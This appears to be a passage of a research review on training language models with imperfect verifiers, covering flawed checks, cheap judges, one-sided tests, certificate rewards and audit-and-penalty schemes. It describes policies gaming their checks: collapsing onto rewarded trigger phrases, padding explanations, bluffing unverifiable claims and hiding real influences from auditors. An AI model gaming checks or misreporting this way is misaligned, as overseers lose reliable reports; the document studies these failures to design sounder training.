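To predict which triggers cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues calculated each trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, under the true reward, of outputs that contain it. They trained a separate model for each of about 60 three-word phrases. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of outputs at the start and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. Rewarding it reduced accuracy to about 2%, because the model repeated its instructions endlessly instead of answering. The phrase "let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of outputs. The model learned to answer correctly without using the phrase and reached 89% accuracy. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage typically led to a plateau, such as "to the result", which ended at 68%.

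A check with a lower error rate at the start of training can lead to a worse outcome. Egashira and colleagues tested a check that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct value. It accepted fewer wrong answers than a check that allowed near misses on both sides, but the policies trained with it did worse, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate.

The trigger must also be rewarded reliably for policies to exploit it. When the "python" rule applied to only half of the outputs containing the word, the policies no longer exploited it and training was close to normal. Using the word then earned an average reward of only about 0.5, and honest reasoning soon earned more as the policy improved. Auditing half of these outputs and removing the reward from the wrong ones would have the same average effect.

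The main pattern held for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model, but it depends on what a model already tends to write. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never produced the word "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it.

### Explanations that cite everything

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast on a task with a more detailed true reward. Models with about 4 billion parameters explained why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked an action. Each case had ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. There were only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program could work out exactly which features determined each decision. The true reward was high if an explanation cited those features and no others.

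One flawed check scored explanations only on whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Adding irrelevant features never lowers this score, and the policy learned to add them. One explanation cited eight features when three would have been enough. The check's score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true reward instead raised that reward to 0.871, averaged over two runs.

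Another check tested only whether the explanation gave the right decision. Nearly every output passed, so 137 of the 150 training steps provided no signal and the true reward hardly changed. Random errors weakened learning without teaching the model a trick for passing the check. A language model judge caused no measurable harm.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each check's selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. It was 0.208 for the check that rewarded padding and 0.308 for a check that had a 30% chance of misreading each feature. A better prediction of the harm must also account for whether a check tends to score explanations too high or too low, because selection error alone would make padding look like the smaller problem. In ten further comparisons, training on the check that rewarded padding always produced a worse policy than training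 on the true reward, and a clearly worse one in seven, but the size of the loss varied too much between set-ups to support a general estimate.

### The case for cheap judges

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) studied the natural errors of language models used as judges. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to answer medical questions, and the largest also to answer legal and financial ones. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria worth positive or negative points, and a judge decided whether the answer met each criterion. Three expensive models that were not used in training, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, graded the trained models.

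For the 8-billion-parameter policy, the cheap judge Gemma 4 26B came within 1 point of the best judge tested, on average. It achieved 95% of the possible improvement and cut grading costs by 98.8%. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. An even cheaper selection of judges came within 2.7 points on average, but on the full set of medical questions it fell 6.2 points short and achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

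These results support using inexpensive judges more than using inaccurate ones. Most of Gemma's savings came from its low price per token. Weak judges caused harm. The smallest policy ended well below its starting score after training with LFM2 24B, which often disagreed with the expensive models.

Agreement with the expensive models did not always predict successful training either. On the harder medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had about the same F1 score, 0.76. Training with Gemma as the judge gave some of the best results, whereas training with Qwen3 8B left scores lower than before training. Plesner and colleagues did not determine why.

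Plesner and colleagues did not train a policy with any of the expensive judges, so the best judge they tested may not be the best available. They ran no controlled repeats, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance. They also ran no dedicated test for tricks that exploit a judge, and a trick that fooled the training judge and all three graders would have looked like progress.

### Does the kind of error explain the disagreement?

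The distinction between random and learnable errors explains the most extreme results. No result in Egashira and colleagues' random-error experiments was nearly as severe as the "python" collapse, even when the check accepted half of all wrong answers. Real judges can fail in the same way as these artificial checks. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a language model judge that accepted generic opening phrases. About 94% of the policy's outputs ended up containing only "Thought Process:".

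The distinction between random and systematic errors also makes the success of cheap judges less surprising. A judge can make many mistakes without rewarding any one trick that the policy is likely to find. A trick that satisfies a whole list of criteria may also be harder to find than one that satisfies a single test. Both explanations are plausible, but the medical, legal and financial experiments did not test either.

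Some results with random errors don't fit the claim that noise only delays learning. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The researchers injected false positives and false negatives at controlled rates and tried to compensate by sampling more outputs per prompt. The accuracy gap persisted, and each increase in computing brought a smaller benefit. They conclude that better checking and more computing are not interchangeable.

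This result is strong evidence against using extra computing to sample more outputs per group, but weaker evidence about where learning would eventually end. Larger groups make each update less noisy, but in the theory of Rad and colleagues, the average speed of learning depends on J and σ, which don't change with group size. Catching up would take more steps. The same may be true of the OLMo3 model that finished 13.5 points behind after training with half of its correct answers rejected. A trainer with a fixed number of steps gets a worse model, whether or not it would eventually have caught up.

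The studies also disagree about which type of error costs more. False positives did more damage in the Python experiments, and false negatives did more damage on GSM8K. The formula for the speed of learning suggests an explanation. Take two checks with the same J, one that only rejects some correct outputs and one that only accepts some wrong ones. The variance of their rewards is

false negatives only: Jm × (1 − Jm)

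false positives only: J(1 − m) × [1 − J(1 − m)]

Training speed is proportional to J/σ, so if two checks have the same J, training is faster with the one that has the smaller variance. The variances are equal when half the outputs are right (m = 1/2). False positives slow training more than false negatives do when most outputs are wrong, and less when most are right.

This fits the Python experiments, where the model never solved more than 21% of the validation problems. It also fits OLMo3, which reached high accuracy and lost more from false negatives. It would fit GSM8K if the models solved most of those problems. But Qwen3 also reached high accuracy in the arithmetic experiments and did slightly worse with false positives than with false negatives, so the formula is at best part of the explanation.

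### How to tell whether a check is good enough

The training record does not show which accepted outputs are wrong, so measuring J requires some strong checks, though perhaps not many. Suppose strong checks identify 100 correct outputs and 100 wrong ones, and the cheap check accepts 90 of the correct outputs and 30 of the wrong ones. The estimate of J is then 0.6, with a margin of error of about 0.11.

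That estimate describes only the policy's current outputs. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge, used without reference answers, whose rejection rate for wrong outputs fell from 68% to 17% as the model it judged became stronger. Even if its TPR stayed at 0.9, its J would have fallen from 0.58 to 0.07.

A small random sample can also miss a trigger that is still rare. If one output in a thousand contains the trigger, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of missing it. The trainer can look for such weaknesses directly by writing faulty outputs and scoring them, as Arunkumar and colleagues did with deliberately padded explanations. This works only for faults that someone has thought of.

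Occasional strong checks during training can limit the damage from weaker ones. Egashira and colleagues alternated between a flawed check and an exact one. When they used the exact check at one step in ten, most of the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required the exact check at every second step. In most cases, the policies kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so the flawed check on its own still accepted nearly everything.

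## When only part of an answer is checked

A check can be exact about what it covers and still leave most of an output unexamined. Twenty tests cover only twenty of a program's millions of possible inputs. Some claims can come with a proof that a program can verify, but their opposites cannot. A reviewer with half an hour can look up ten of an answer's forty statements. In all these cases the trainer can check only part of each output, and what the policy learns depends on which part is checked.

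### Tests that refute but never certify

A failed test proves that a program is wrong, but a pass shows only that the test found no fault. Suppose a fault affects a fraction f of all inputs and the trainer draws m test inputs at random. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − f, so the chance that all of them miss it is

(1 − f)^m

A program that is wrong on one input in twenty (f = 0.05) passes all 20 tests (m = 20) 36% of the time, so its average reward is 0.36, compared with 1 for a correct program. Reducing the chance of a miss below 5% takes 59 tests. A fault that affects one input in a thousand goes undetected by 20 tests 98% of the time, and reducing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 tests.

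The formula assumes that each output is tested on new random inputs. If training reuses the same 20 tests, the policy can learn to write code that passes only those 20, like the stored list that passed three Fibonacci tests.

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, use the term one-sided verifiability for checks whose rejections are reliable but whose passes are not. They measured several such checks on the outputs of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, before any reinforcement learning.

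| Problems | Check | Wrong outputs rejected | Passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | Public tests | 91.3% | 20.7% |
| TACO (programming) | Public tests | 87.9% | 64.5% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Format and permitted values | 34.8% | 73.0% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model looks for errors in its own solution | 12.5% | 46.3% |

The first three checks never reject a correct output, so their Youden's index, J, equals the share of wrong outputs they reject. But about 4% of the solutions that the self-check on mathematics rejected were correct.

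CodeContests has an average of only 1.9 public tests per problem, compared with 12 in the full suite. Two tests can catch 91% of wrong programs only if most wrong programs fail on most inputs. TACO's tests are nearly as good at rejecting wrong programs, but the model solves far fewer of its problems, so the few wrong programs that pass still outnumber the correct ones.

### Training on failures alone

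Xu and colleagues propose a training method, Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), that penalises outputs that fail a check but doesn't reward those that pass. The trainer samples 16 outputs per prompt, checks them and makes the failed ones less likely.

The first factor compares the policy with a frozen copy of the starting model. Let Δ be the logarithm of a failure's current probability minus the logarithm of its probability under that copy. The penalty is proportional to

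2 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

This equals 1 at the start, when Δ = 0, and shrinks as the failure becomes rarer. With β = 0.1, it drops to 0.54 once the failure is about 22,000 times less likely than at the start. This decrease keeps training from pushing ever harder against outputs that the policy has already mostly stopped producing.

The second factor is the share of the group that passed. If 4 of 16 outputs pass, each of the 12 failures gets a weight of 0.25, and if 12 pass, each of the 4 failures gets 0.75. The total is 3 in both cases. If none pass, the weight is zero and the trainer skips the prompt. Xu and colleagues argue that lowering the probability of 16 failures doesn't show the model which outputs to make more likely, and may well make new failures more likely.

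Even when passes earn no reward, penalizing failures shifts probability to other outputs, including errors that the check accepts. Like the forward correction for noisy checks, a reward of 0 for a pass and −1 for a failure only subtracts a constant from the usual rewards of 1 and 0, so the average update stays the same. The difference between NOPO's and GRPO's results must therefore have other causes. Possible causes are the fading penalty, the different weighting of prompts, and the noise in small groups, where GRPO reinforces whichever passes the trainer happened to sample.

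The results differ a good deal. The table shows the percentage of problems Qwen3-4B solved within a given number of attempts, with solutions judged by the full test suites. LiveCodeBench is another set of programming problems.

| Training | CodeContests: 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts | LiveCodeBench: 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 | 26.0 | 34.4 | 42.3 |
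| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 | 29.4 | 36.2 | 41.7 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 | 25.3 | 39.6 | 50.9 |

On CodeContests, GRPO made the model's first attempt much better but narrowed the range of problems it could solve at all, while NOPO widened that range and hardly changed the first attempt. With 512 attempts at each problem, the NOPO-trained model solved 160 of the 239 problems, including 120 of the 122 that the original model could solve.

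Someone who uses only the first answer is better off with GRPO. More attempts help only if there is a way to recognise a correct one, and after NOPO training about 17% of the programs that passed the public tests were still wrong, down slightly from 21% before training. Under GRPO that share rose, as one would expect if training favoured errors that the tests miss.

The main experiments used the same problems for training and testing, although training never used the hidden tests. Results on other problems are more informative. A model trained on CodeContests with NOPO solved an average of 29.5% of problems in three other programming sets within 16 attempts, compared with 23.3% when trained with GRPO and 23.7% for the original model.

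NOPO training also has to be monitored, because long runs can make the policy's outputs more and more random. The researchers kept the last version saved before this happened. The method depends on the check finding enough failures. On OlympiadBench, where the self-check caught only about a tenth of wrong solutions, NOPO scored 0.9 points higher than GRPO with the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.5 points lower with an 8-billion-parameter one.

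### Answers that carry a certificate

Some outputs include evidence that a program can verify. Suppose a model has to decide whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it can include an input on which the function fails, and a program can check this counterexample by running the function. No comparable evidence exists for "correct", because passing tests doesn't prove that a function is correct.

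*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what happens when training rewards a claim that nobody can verify, such as that a program is correct. In the paper, a "bluff" is making this claim when it is false. An "attempt" is giving the opposite verdict, here that the program has a bug, together with a certificate. A bluff is always rewarded, but an attempt is rewarded only if the certificate works.

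Most of their experiments use Datalog, a simple logic language in which facts and rules determine whether a goal follows. Both verdicts can have certificates here. A proof shows that the goal is derivable, and a complete list of everything that follows from the facts shows that it is not. The reward depends only on what the checker can see:

| Verdict and certificate | If the goal is derivable | If it is not derivable | Reward |
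|---|---|---|---|
| Derivable, valid proof | Right and proved | Impossible | 1 |
| Derivable, no valid proof | Right, but the proof failed | Bluff | b |
| Not derivable, valid list | Impossible | Right and proved | r |
| Not derivable, no valid list | Wrong | Right, but the list failed | 0 |

In the second row, the checker finds that the proof fails but cannot determine whether a working proof exists. It therefore cannot distinguish a failed proof of a true claim from a bluff, so any partial credit for the first also rewards the second. Rewarding them differently would require already knowing the answer.

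A trainer can avoid the problem in Datalog by setting b to zero, so that only valid certificates are rewarded. Policies trained this way recognised 90% to 99.5% of underivable goals throughout. Bottman and Oblomkov used a positive b to imitate the Python case, where rewarding only certified claims would mean never rewarding the verdict "correct". They likewise left hidden tests that could have exposed every bluff out of the Python reward, so that each buggy program represented one whose fault the tests miss.

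### When attempts beat bluffs

Let s be the probability that an attempt's certificate is valid. On a buggy program, an attempt earns sr on average and a bluff earns b. GRPO compares the two within a group, so it favours attempts if

sr / b > 1

For example, a 3-billion-parameter coding model started with s = 0.735, and b was 0.3. If the reward for a valid counterexample was r = 0.388, the average reward for an attempt was 0.285, slightly less than for a bluff. If r was 0.817, the average reward for an attempt was 0.60, and in a group of four bluffs and four attempts the average advantage was −0.15 for bluffs and +0.15 for attempts. Like the experiments, these calculations don't divide by the standard deviation. Doing so would move the threshold.

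The next table shows where training with different payments ended. Each row after the first is a single run of 100 steps.

| r | sr/b | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 66% | 80% |
| 0.388 | 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.510 | 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 0.817 | 2.00 | 74% | 79% |
| 1.225 | 3.00 | 93% | 45% |

Just below the threshold, the model stopped reporting bugs. The simple comparison explains that result, but not the harm to correct programs at 3 or the run at 1.25, which fell to 0% before it began to recover.

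Both effects come from the other half of the training set. On correct programs, "correct" is the right verdict and training reinforces it. The same parameters produce the verdict on buggy programs, so some of this push carries over and adds to the pull of the bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov estimate that a training step makes the policy report more bugs only if

s̃r / b > 1 + κ

Here s̃ is the success rate with more weight on programs about which the policy is undecided. For the Python task,

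κ = g × W₁ / W₂

W₁ is the sum of h(1 − h) over correct programs, and W₂ is the same sum over buggy ones, where h is the probability that the policy calls a program buggy. The product h(1 − h) is largest when the policy is equally likely to give either verdict and zero when it always gives the same one. The factor g measures how strongly an update on a correct program shifts the verdict on a buggy one, relative to an update on another buggy program.

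The coding model's verdicts were about equally uncertain for the two kinds of program, and g was close to 1, so the model needed an sr/b of about 2.1 to improve from the first step. As the verdicts on correct programs settle, W₁ shrinks, κ approaches zero and the threshold returns to 1. A run with an sr/b of 1.25 should therefore get worse at first and improve later, provided the decline doesn't eliminate all attempts.

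The influence also runs the other way, because a large reward for finding bugs teaches the policy to call correct programs buggy too. Based on measurements of the starting models, this should begin at a reward of about 2.2, which fits the damage seen at 3 and its absence at 2. A second model, Phi-3.5-mini, behaved similarly, and after training at 3 it called only 52% of correct programs correct. The usable range for this reward is therefore narrow, and raising the reward for verified answers stops helping well before it becomes extreme.

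### How practice shifts the threshold

The success rate s changes during training because a checker rewards only certificates that work. To isolate this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that ignored the certificate and gave a reward of r at random, with probability equal to the model's initial success rate, so that the two rewards had the same average at the start.

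In the runs on Datalog goals with proofs two levels deep, sr/b started at 0.95, just below the threshold of 1. In all four runs with the checker, recognition of underivable goals first fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85% after 160 steps. Practice had raised s from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1 before attempts died out. All four lottery runs ended with recognition at 1% or less. When the ratio started at 0.80, even the runs with the checker collapsed.

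This suggests raising the success rate before cutting the reward. On harder goals, with proofs three levels deep, the researchers first rewarded only valid certificates, which raised s from 0.66 to 0.77. They then switched to a reward under which the original model had a ratio of 0.92 and the improved model had a ratio of 1.07. Three runs from the improved model ended at 78% to 82%, while three from the original model ended at 20% to 47%.

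The collapsed policies could still tell derivable goals from underivable ones. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to separate the two kinds of goal. In ten collapsed policies, the same probe still ranked a random pair, one goal of each kind, correctly 92% to 99% of the time, even though the policies called almost everything derivable. A trainer who saw only the verdicts might have concluded that the task was too hard.

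Across four Datalog settings, the two coding models and a mathematics task, no run that started with sr/b above 1 collapsed. The models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the measured thresholds are based on one or two runs at each end. The rule is easier than most to apply before training, because one can estimate s by sampling certificates from the starting model and running the checker on them.

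### Checking what the model says is important

A long answer may contain many claims that someone could check, but each check takes effort. A natural way to save effort is to check only the claims that the answer presents as most important. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* that this rewards a model for presenting nothing as important.

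In this setting, a model answers a question and rates from 0 to 1 how much each part of the input influenced its answer. An auditor tests a rating by replacing that part of the input and seeing whether the answer changes. A part's true influence is the share of replacements that change the answer. For each rating tested, the model's penalty is the squared difference between the rating and the measured influence.

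Suppose there are two parts. Replacing the first changes the answer half the time, and replacing the second never does, so the truthful ratings are 0.5 and 0. The auditor can make only one replacement. The measured influence of the first part is then either 0 or 1, so even the truthful rating loses 0.25 whenever the auditor tests that part, and this loss from noise causes the problem.

The table gives the average score of three reports under three rules. Under the first, a part's chance of being audited is proportional to its rating, so a report of all zeros is not audited. The second adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever the auditor tests a rating above zero. Under the third, each part has a 50% chance of being audited, whatever its rating.

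| Ratings | Proportional audits | Proportional audits with bonus | Equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0 (truthful) | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 0 and 0 (silent) | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 and 0.25 (inflated) | −0.1875 | 0.3125 | −0.156 |

With proportional audits, the model scores best by staying silent, because that avoids the noise. The bonus makes silence unattractive, but the model then gains by also rating the irrelevant part, which diverts some audits to a part whose measured influence is always zero. It could score even higher, 0.49, by hiding the part that mattered with a rating of 0 and rating the irrelevant part 0.1.

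When every part of the answer has the same chance of being audited, the truthful report is best. The loss from noise is the same whatever the model reports, so only the accuracy of the ratings affects its score. Zhang and colleagues prove this for any rule that gives every part a positive chance of an audit, as long as that chance doesn't depend on the ratings.

Auditors may still want to concentrate on what seems important. They can compromise by spending a fraction α of the budget evenly and the rest in proportion to the ratings. In calculations based on real model answers, an α of 10% made about 98% of the best-scoring ratings truthful. The required fraction depends on the noise. In the two-part example, truthful reporting scores higher than silence only if α exceeds two thirds, or 40% if each audit uses three replacements. The general proof compares truthful reporting only with complete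 silence, so a partly distorted report might still score higher.

Those calculations used a simulated agent that always chose the best-scoring report. With proportional audits, it reported 63.1% of influences truthfully and set the other 36.9% to zero. With the bonus, it inflated 63.1% of them. The matching figures suggest that the truthful ratings in the first case were for parts that had no influence, and that the agent hid every real influence.

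Zhang and colleagues asked five commercial models to choose from a list of reports, but did not train any models under these rules. When the list showed each report's expected reward, the models nearly always chose silence under proportional audits and the truthful report under equal chances. When the researchers only described the audit rule, the models chose the truthful report much less often. Reinforcement learning could still teach a policy to stay silent without reasoning about the audit rule, but these experiments don't show how quickly or reliably it would do so.

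Models also give misleading ratings when they have no incentive to. One test question described an interview in which Helen failed the mathematics questions and John did well, then asked who was good at mathematics. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered John and rated the candidates' identities 0, but swapping the identities changed its answer. Proportional audits would never have tested a rating of 0.

### Sampling from a required list of claims

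Equal chances work here because the input fixes the list of things to rate. A trainer can create a similar list by requiring every output to make certain claims and rejecting any output that omits one. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) models such a rule with two agents, a trader who proposes a transaction and a risk manager who approves or rejects it. The trader states its intent, whether the risk is within the limit, whether another measure of exposure is within bounds, and how confident it is. The risk manager audits the proposal with probability q, checking B of these four claims, chosen at random.

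If one claim is false, the chance of finding it is qB/4. For longer answers the calculation is similar. In an answer with 40 claims, two of them false, a random check of ten finds at least one false claim with probability

1 − (30/40 × 29/39) = 44%

Bańka and Chudziak also give a condition under which misreporting brings no expected gain. If a proposer gains V when a bad proposal is approved and loses L when it is caught, and good and bad proposals take the same effort to write, the chance of detection must be at least V/(V + L).

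In their simulation, both agents were instances of GPT-4.1, prompted rather than trained. The researchers focused on proposals that were within the limits but close to them. The risk manager approved over 96% of these when they included the required claims and at most about 9% when they didn't, so staying silent greatly reduced a proposal's chance of approval.

The researchers also report that checking one claim was about as safe as checking all four, with bad proposals making up roughly 1% of approvals or less in both cases. They attribute this to deterrence, but that is doubtful under their own condition for deterrence. With V = 1 and L = 2, the condition requires a one-in-three chance of detection. Audits took place 30% of the time, so even checking all four claims gave at most a 30% chance of detection, and checking one gave a 7.5% chance of finding a single false claim. Bad approvals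 were also below 1% when there were no audits. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4.1 rarely tried to get a bad proposal through. If so, the simulation is weak evidence about how many claims a trainer would need to check from a policy that had learned to misreport.

### Rewards for factual answers

An audit can check only the claims an answer contains, and in a free-form answer the policy determines what those are. A claim-level factuality reward splits the answer into separate statements, compares some or all of them with a reference, and combines the verdicts into one score. How it combines them determines whether the policy learns to be accurate or just to make fewer claims.

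The most obvious score is the share of claims that are true. It suits a limited checking budget because the share in a random sample of claims equals, on average, the share in the whole answer. It also favours short answers. If a policy could state ten facts that are each 95% likely to be true and another ten that are each 70% likely, it would score 95% on average by stating only the first ten and 82.5% by stating all twenty.

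| Answer | True claims (average) | False claims (average) | Share true | True minus 2 × false | True minus 4 × false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, 99% certain | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| The ten surer facts | 9.5 | 0.5 | 95% | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| All twenty facts | 16.5 | 3.5 | 82.5% | 9.5 | 2.5 |

If a policy is rewarded for the share of its claims that are true, its best answer is a single safe sentence. If it instead earns one point for each true claim and loses λ points for each false one, it should include a claim when the chance of that claim being true exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 67% for λ = 2 and 80% for λ = 4.

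A sum rewards any true statement, even a trivial one, so a policy can gain reward by adding facts that nobody asked for. To prevent this, a trainer can count only claims that help to answer the question, or list the points to check before seeing the answer and score each missing point as a failure. The second approach makes the choice of what to audit independent of the answer's content, as equal chances do for ratings.

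Vague claims are harder to discourage. "The bridge opened in the 1880s" is true whenever "the bridge opened in 1887" is true, so a reward for truth alone never favours the exact date. The trainer has to give more reward for detail. If a correct year earns 3 points, a correct decade earns 1 and any false claim loses 2, then stating the year has the higher expected reward when the year is more than 60% as likely to be right as the decade. Somebody also has to judge how specific each claim is, which adds another check that a policy can exploit.

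The calculations assume that the policy weighs each claim separately. Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics experiment suggests that a small model may not. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved grade-school problems and could answer "I don't know". The reward was 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one, and 0 for "I don't know". The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so answering earned more on average than "I don't know" if λ was below 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34.

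| Penalty λ, relative to 2.34 | Share of new problems left unanswered after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 0.8 times | 3% |
| 1.25 times | 6% |
| Four times | At least 99% (two runs) |

At the highest penalty, about 9.4, a problem was worth answering if the model had at least a 90% chance of getting it right. Yet the trained models declined even the problems that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. They had learned to decline in general rather than to recognize which answers to doubt. At 1.25 times the threshold, the model kept answering because its accuracy rose above the required 75% within 40 steps, before it had learned to decline.

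At low penalties, the models in the same experiment failed in the opposite way and kept answering most of the problems they were likely to get wrong. Training with a reward model can also lead to either extreme, as it did with the policies that invented details and those that stopped answering.

Several remedies try to make the choice between answering and declining depend on the question. Bottman and Oblomkov describe one that adds unanswerable mathematics problems to the training set and rewards refusal only on those, which restored refusals that ordinary reinforcement learning had suppressed. Fixed rewards had locked policies into refusing too much early in training, so another remedy, KARL, lets the policy explore first and teaches it when to decline later. A third sets the reward for declining according to how often the model's sampled answers to a problem are right. All three deal with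 answering or declining a whole question. In an answer with forty claims, the policy can also drop a doubtful claim, make it vague or surround it with safe ones, and a check of ten claims has to be designed to account for all these options.

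## How often to audit and how much to penalise

A trainer who cannot run more audits can instead penalise each error found more heavily. Economists have studied this trade-off since 1968, when Gary Becker modelled offenders as weighing the gain from a crime against the chance of being caught and the severity of the punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to language models.

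Suppose that a pass earns 1, an accepted error exposed by an audit earns −F, and p is the audit probability. If an honest attempt succeeds half the time, accepted errors stop paying when their average reward falls below 0.5:

(1 − p) − pF < 0.5

| Audit probability (p) | F must exceed | Expected fine at that point (pF) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 9 | 0.45 |
| 2% | 24 | 0.48 |

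In Becker's model, equal expected fines deter equally. If audits are expensive and penalties cost nothing, the cheapest policy is then to audit very rarely and punish very severely. The expected fine in the table is not quite constant because an audit also takes away the undeserved reward of 1, so p(1 + F), rather than pF, has to exceed 0.5. The two are nearly equal when audits are rare.

Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly state verification also addresses which claims to check. A borrower knows how much a project has earned, but the lender can find out only by paying for an inspection. Inspecting every time wastes money, but without inspections the borrower has a reason to claim a loss falsely. Under Townsend's contract, the borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender inspects only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay it. In training, a policy gets more reward when its output passes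 a quick check, so the trainer audits only the outputs that pass.

These calculations assume that offenders know the audit probability and the penalty, and care only about their average payoff. They also assume that audits are accurate and that penalties have no upper limit. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), which studies audits of people who adjust their data to suit an algorithm, also explicitly assumes that the auditor commits to a rule in advance and that these people can observe it. Most of these assumptions can fail when a trainer audits a language model.

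### When penalties have a limit

*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies how many checks are necessary if penalties cannot exceed a fixed limit. In its example, students report their own scores on a home exam, from 0 to 1, and the teacher can retest some of them in class. The grading rule must make honesty every student's best choice, never give an honest student less than their real score, and never give a grade below −ξ.

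The teacher picks a cutoff γ and gives it, unchecked, to everyone who reports γ or less. A student who reports a higher score t gets a retest with probability

(t − γ) / (t + ξ)

A student whose retest contradicts their report gets −ξ. A false report above the cutoff then earns γ on average, the same amount every student can get without lying. With γ = 0.5, a student who reports a score of 1 must have a 20% chance of being retested if the largest penalty is 1.5, and a 2% chance if it is 24, as in the table above. If the worst possible grade is 0, the chance must be 50%. Meir and colleagues prove that for any scheme that meets the three requirements, some choice of γ requires no more retests and produces grades that are at least as accurate.

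A high cutoff gives weak students too much credit. A student whose real score is 0.1 still gets 0.5. The closest equivalent in training is a fixed reward for admitting uncertainty, which needs no audit but can teach a policy to decline tasks instead of attempting them. Agarwal and colleagues trained a programming model with a positive reward for declining, and it ended up declining almost everything.

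The optimality proof also assumes that a retest reveals the student's real score exactly. If checks are less reliable, an honest student can do badly by chance, and the larger the penalty, the more that student loses. In training, a correct output that an auditor wrongly rejects loses 2.5 if F is 1.5 and 25 if F is 24. The average loss is the same if audits are a tenth as frequent in the second case, but the larger penalty occasionally pushes the policy very strongly away from correct work.

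### What a large penalty does to an update

Group-based training creates a further problem. Suppose a group of eight outputs contains four correct ones, three that failed the initial check, and one that passed it but was found to be wrong in an audit. The three that failed the check earn a reward of 0. The table compares the advantages under penalties of 1.5 and 24 for the audited error, with and without GRPO's optional division by the standard deviation.

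| Output | F = 1.5, no division | F = 24, no division | F = 1.5, with division | F = 24, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.69 | +3.5 | +0.83 | +0.43 |
| Failed | −0.31 | +2.5 | −0.38 | +0.31 |
| Exposed error | −1.81 | −21.5 | −2.19 | −2.64 |

The larger penalty lowers the group's mean so much that failures score above it, so this update makes them more likely. Without the division, such distortions cancel out over many groups, but one penalised output can still outweigh everything else in a single update.

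When GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, raising the penalty has much less effect. No output in a group of eight can score more than 2.65 standard deviations below the mean, however large the penalty. Raising the penalty F from 1.5 to 24 therefore makes the negative advantage of an exposed error only about a fifth larger, which cannot make up for auditing a tenth as often. Under this form of GRPO, a large penalty applied rarely deters errors less than a small one applied often, even if the expected penalty is the same.

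Rare audits give a noisier signal even without the division. In the example at the start of this section, the variance of an accepted error's reward rises from 1.0 at p = 0.2 and F = 1.5 to 12.25 at p = 0.02 and F = 24.

### A test of equal expected fines

Wang and colleagues tested Becker's prediction in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, using the Qwen policy and the small Qwen reward model that had taught it to invent details. An unaudited output kept the small model's score, z_p. An audited one received

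R = z_g − F × max(0, z_p − z_g − τ)

Here z_g is the average score from the two larger reward models that stood in for true quality. The tolerance τ is a level of overrating that 90% of the original policy's outputs did not exceed. An audit therefore replaced the low-compute score with a better one and penalised any overrating beyond the tolerance.

The researchers audited 2%, 5% or 20% of outputs at random, with F set to 50, 20 and 5 respectively, so the expected fine pF was always 1. They chose this value after smaller expected fines had less effect in short pilot runs. Each condition had three runs of 600 steps, with 512 outputs per step. The audits used the larger reward models' scores in training, so those models could no longer judge the result neutrally. Instead, two models from an unrelated family compared the trained policy's responses with the original policy's on 300 prompts.

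| Audits | Share audited | F | Win rate against original policy | Unbacked share of reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 66.6% | 41% |
| Random, without fines | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |
| Random | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| Random | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| Random | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |
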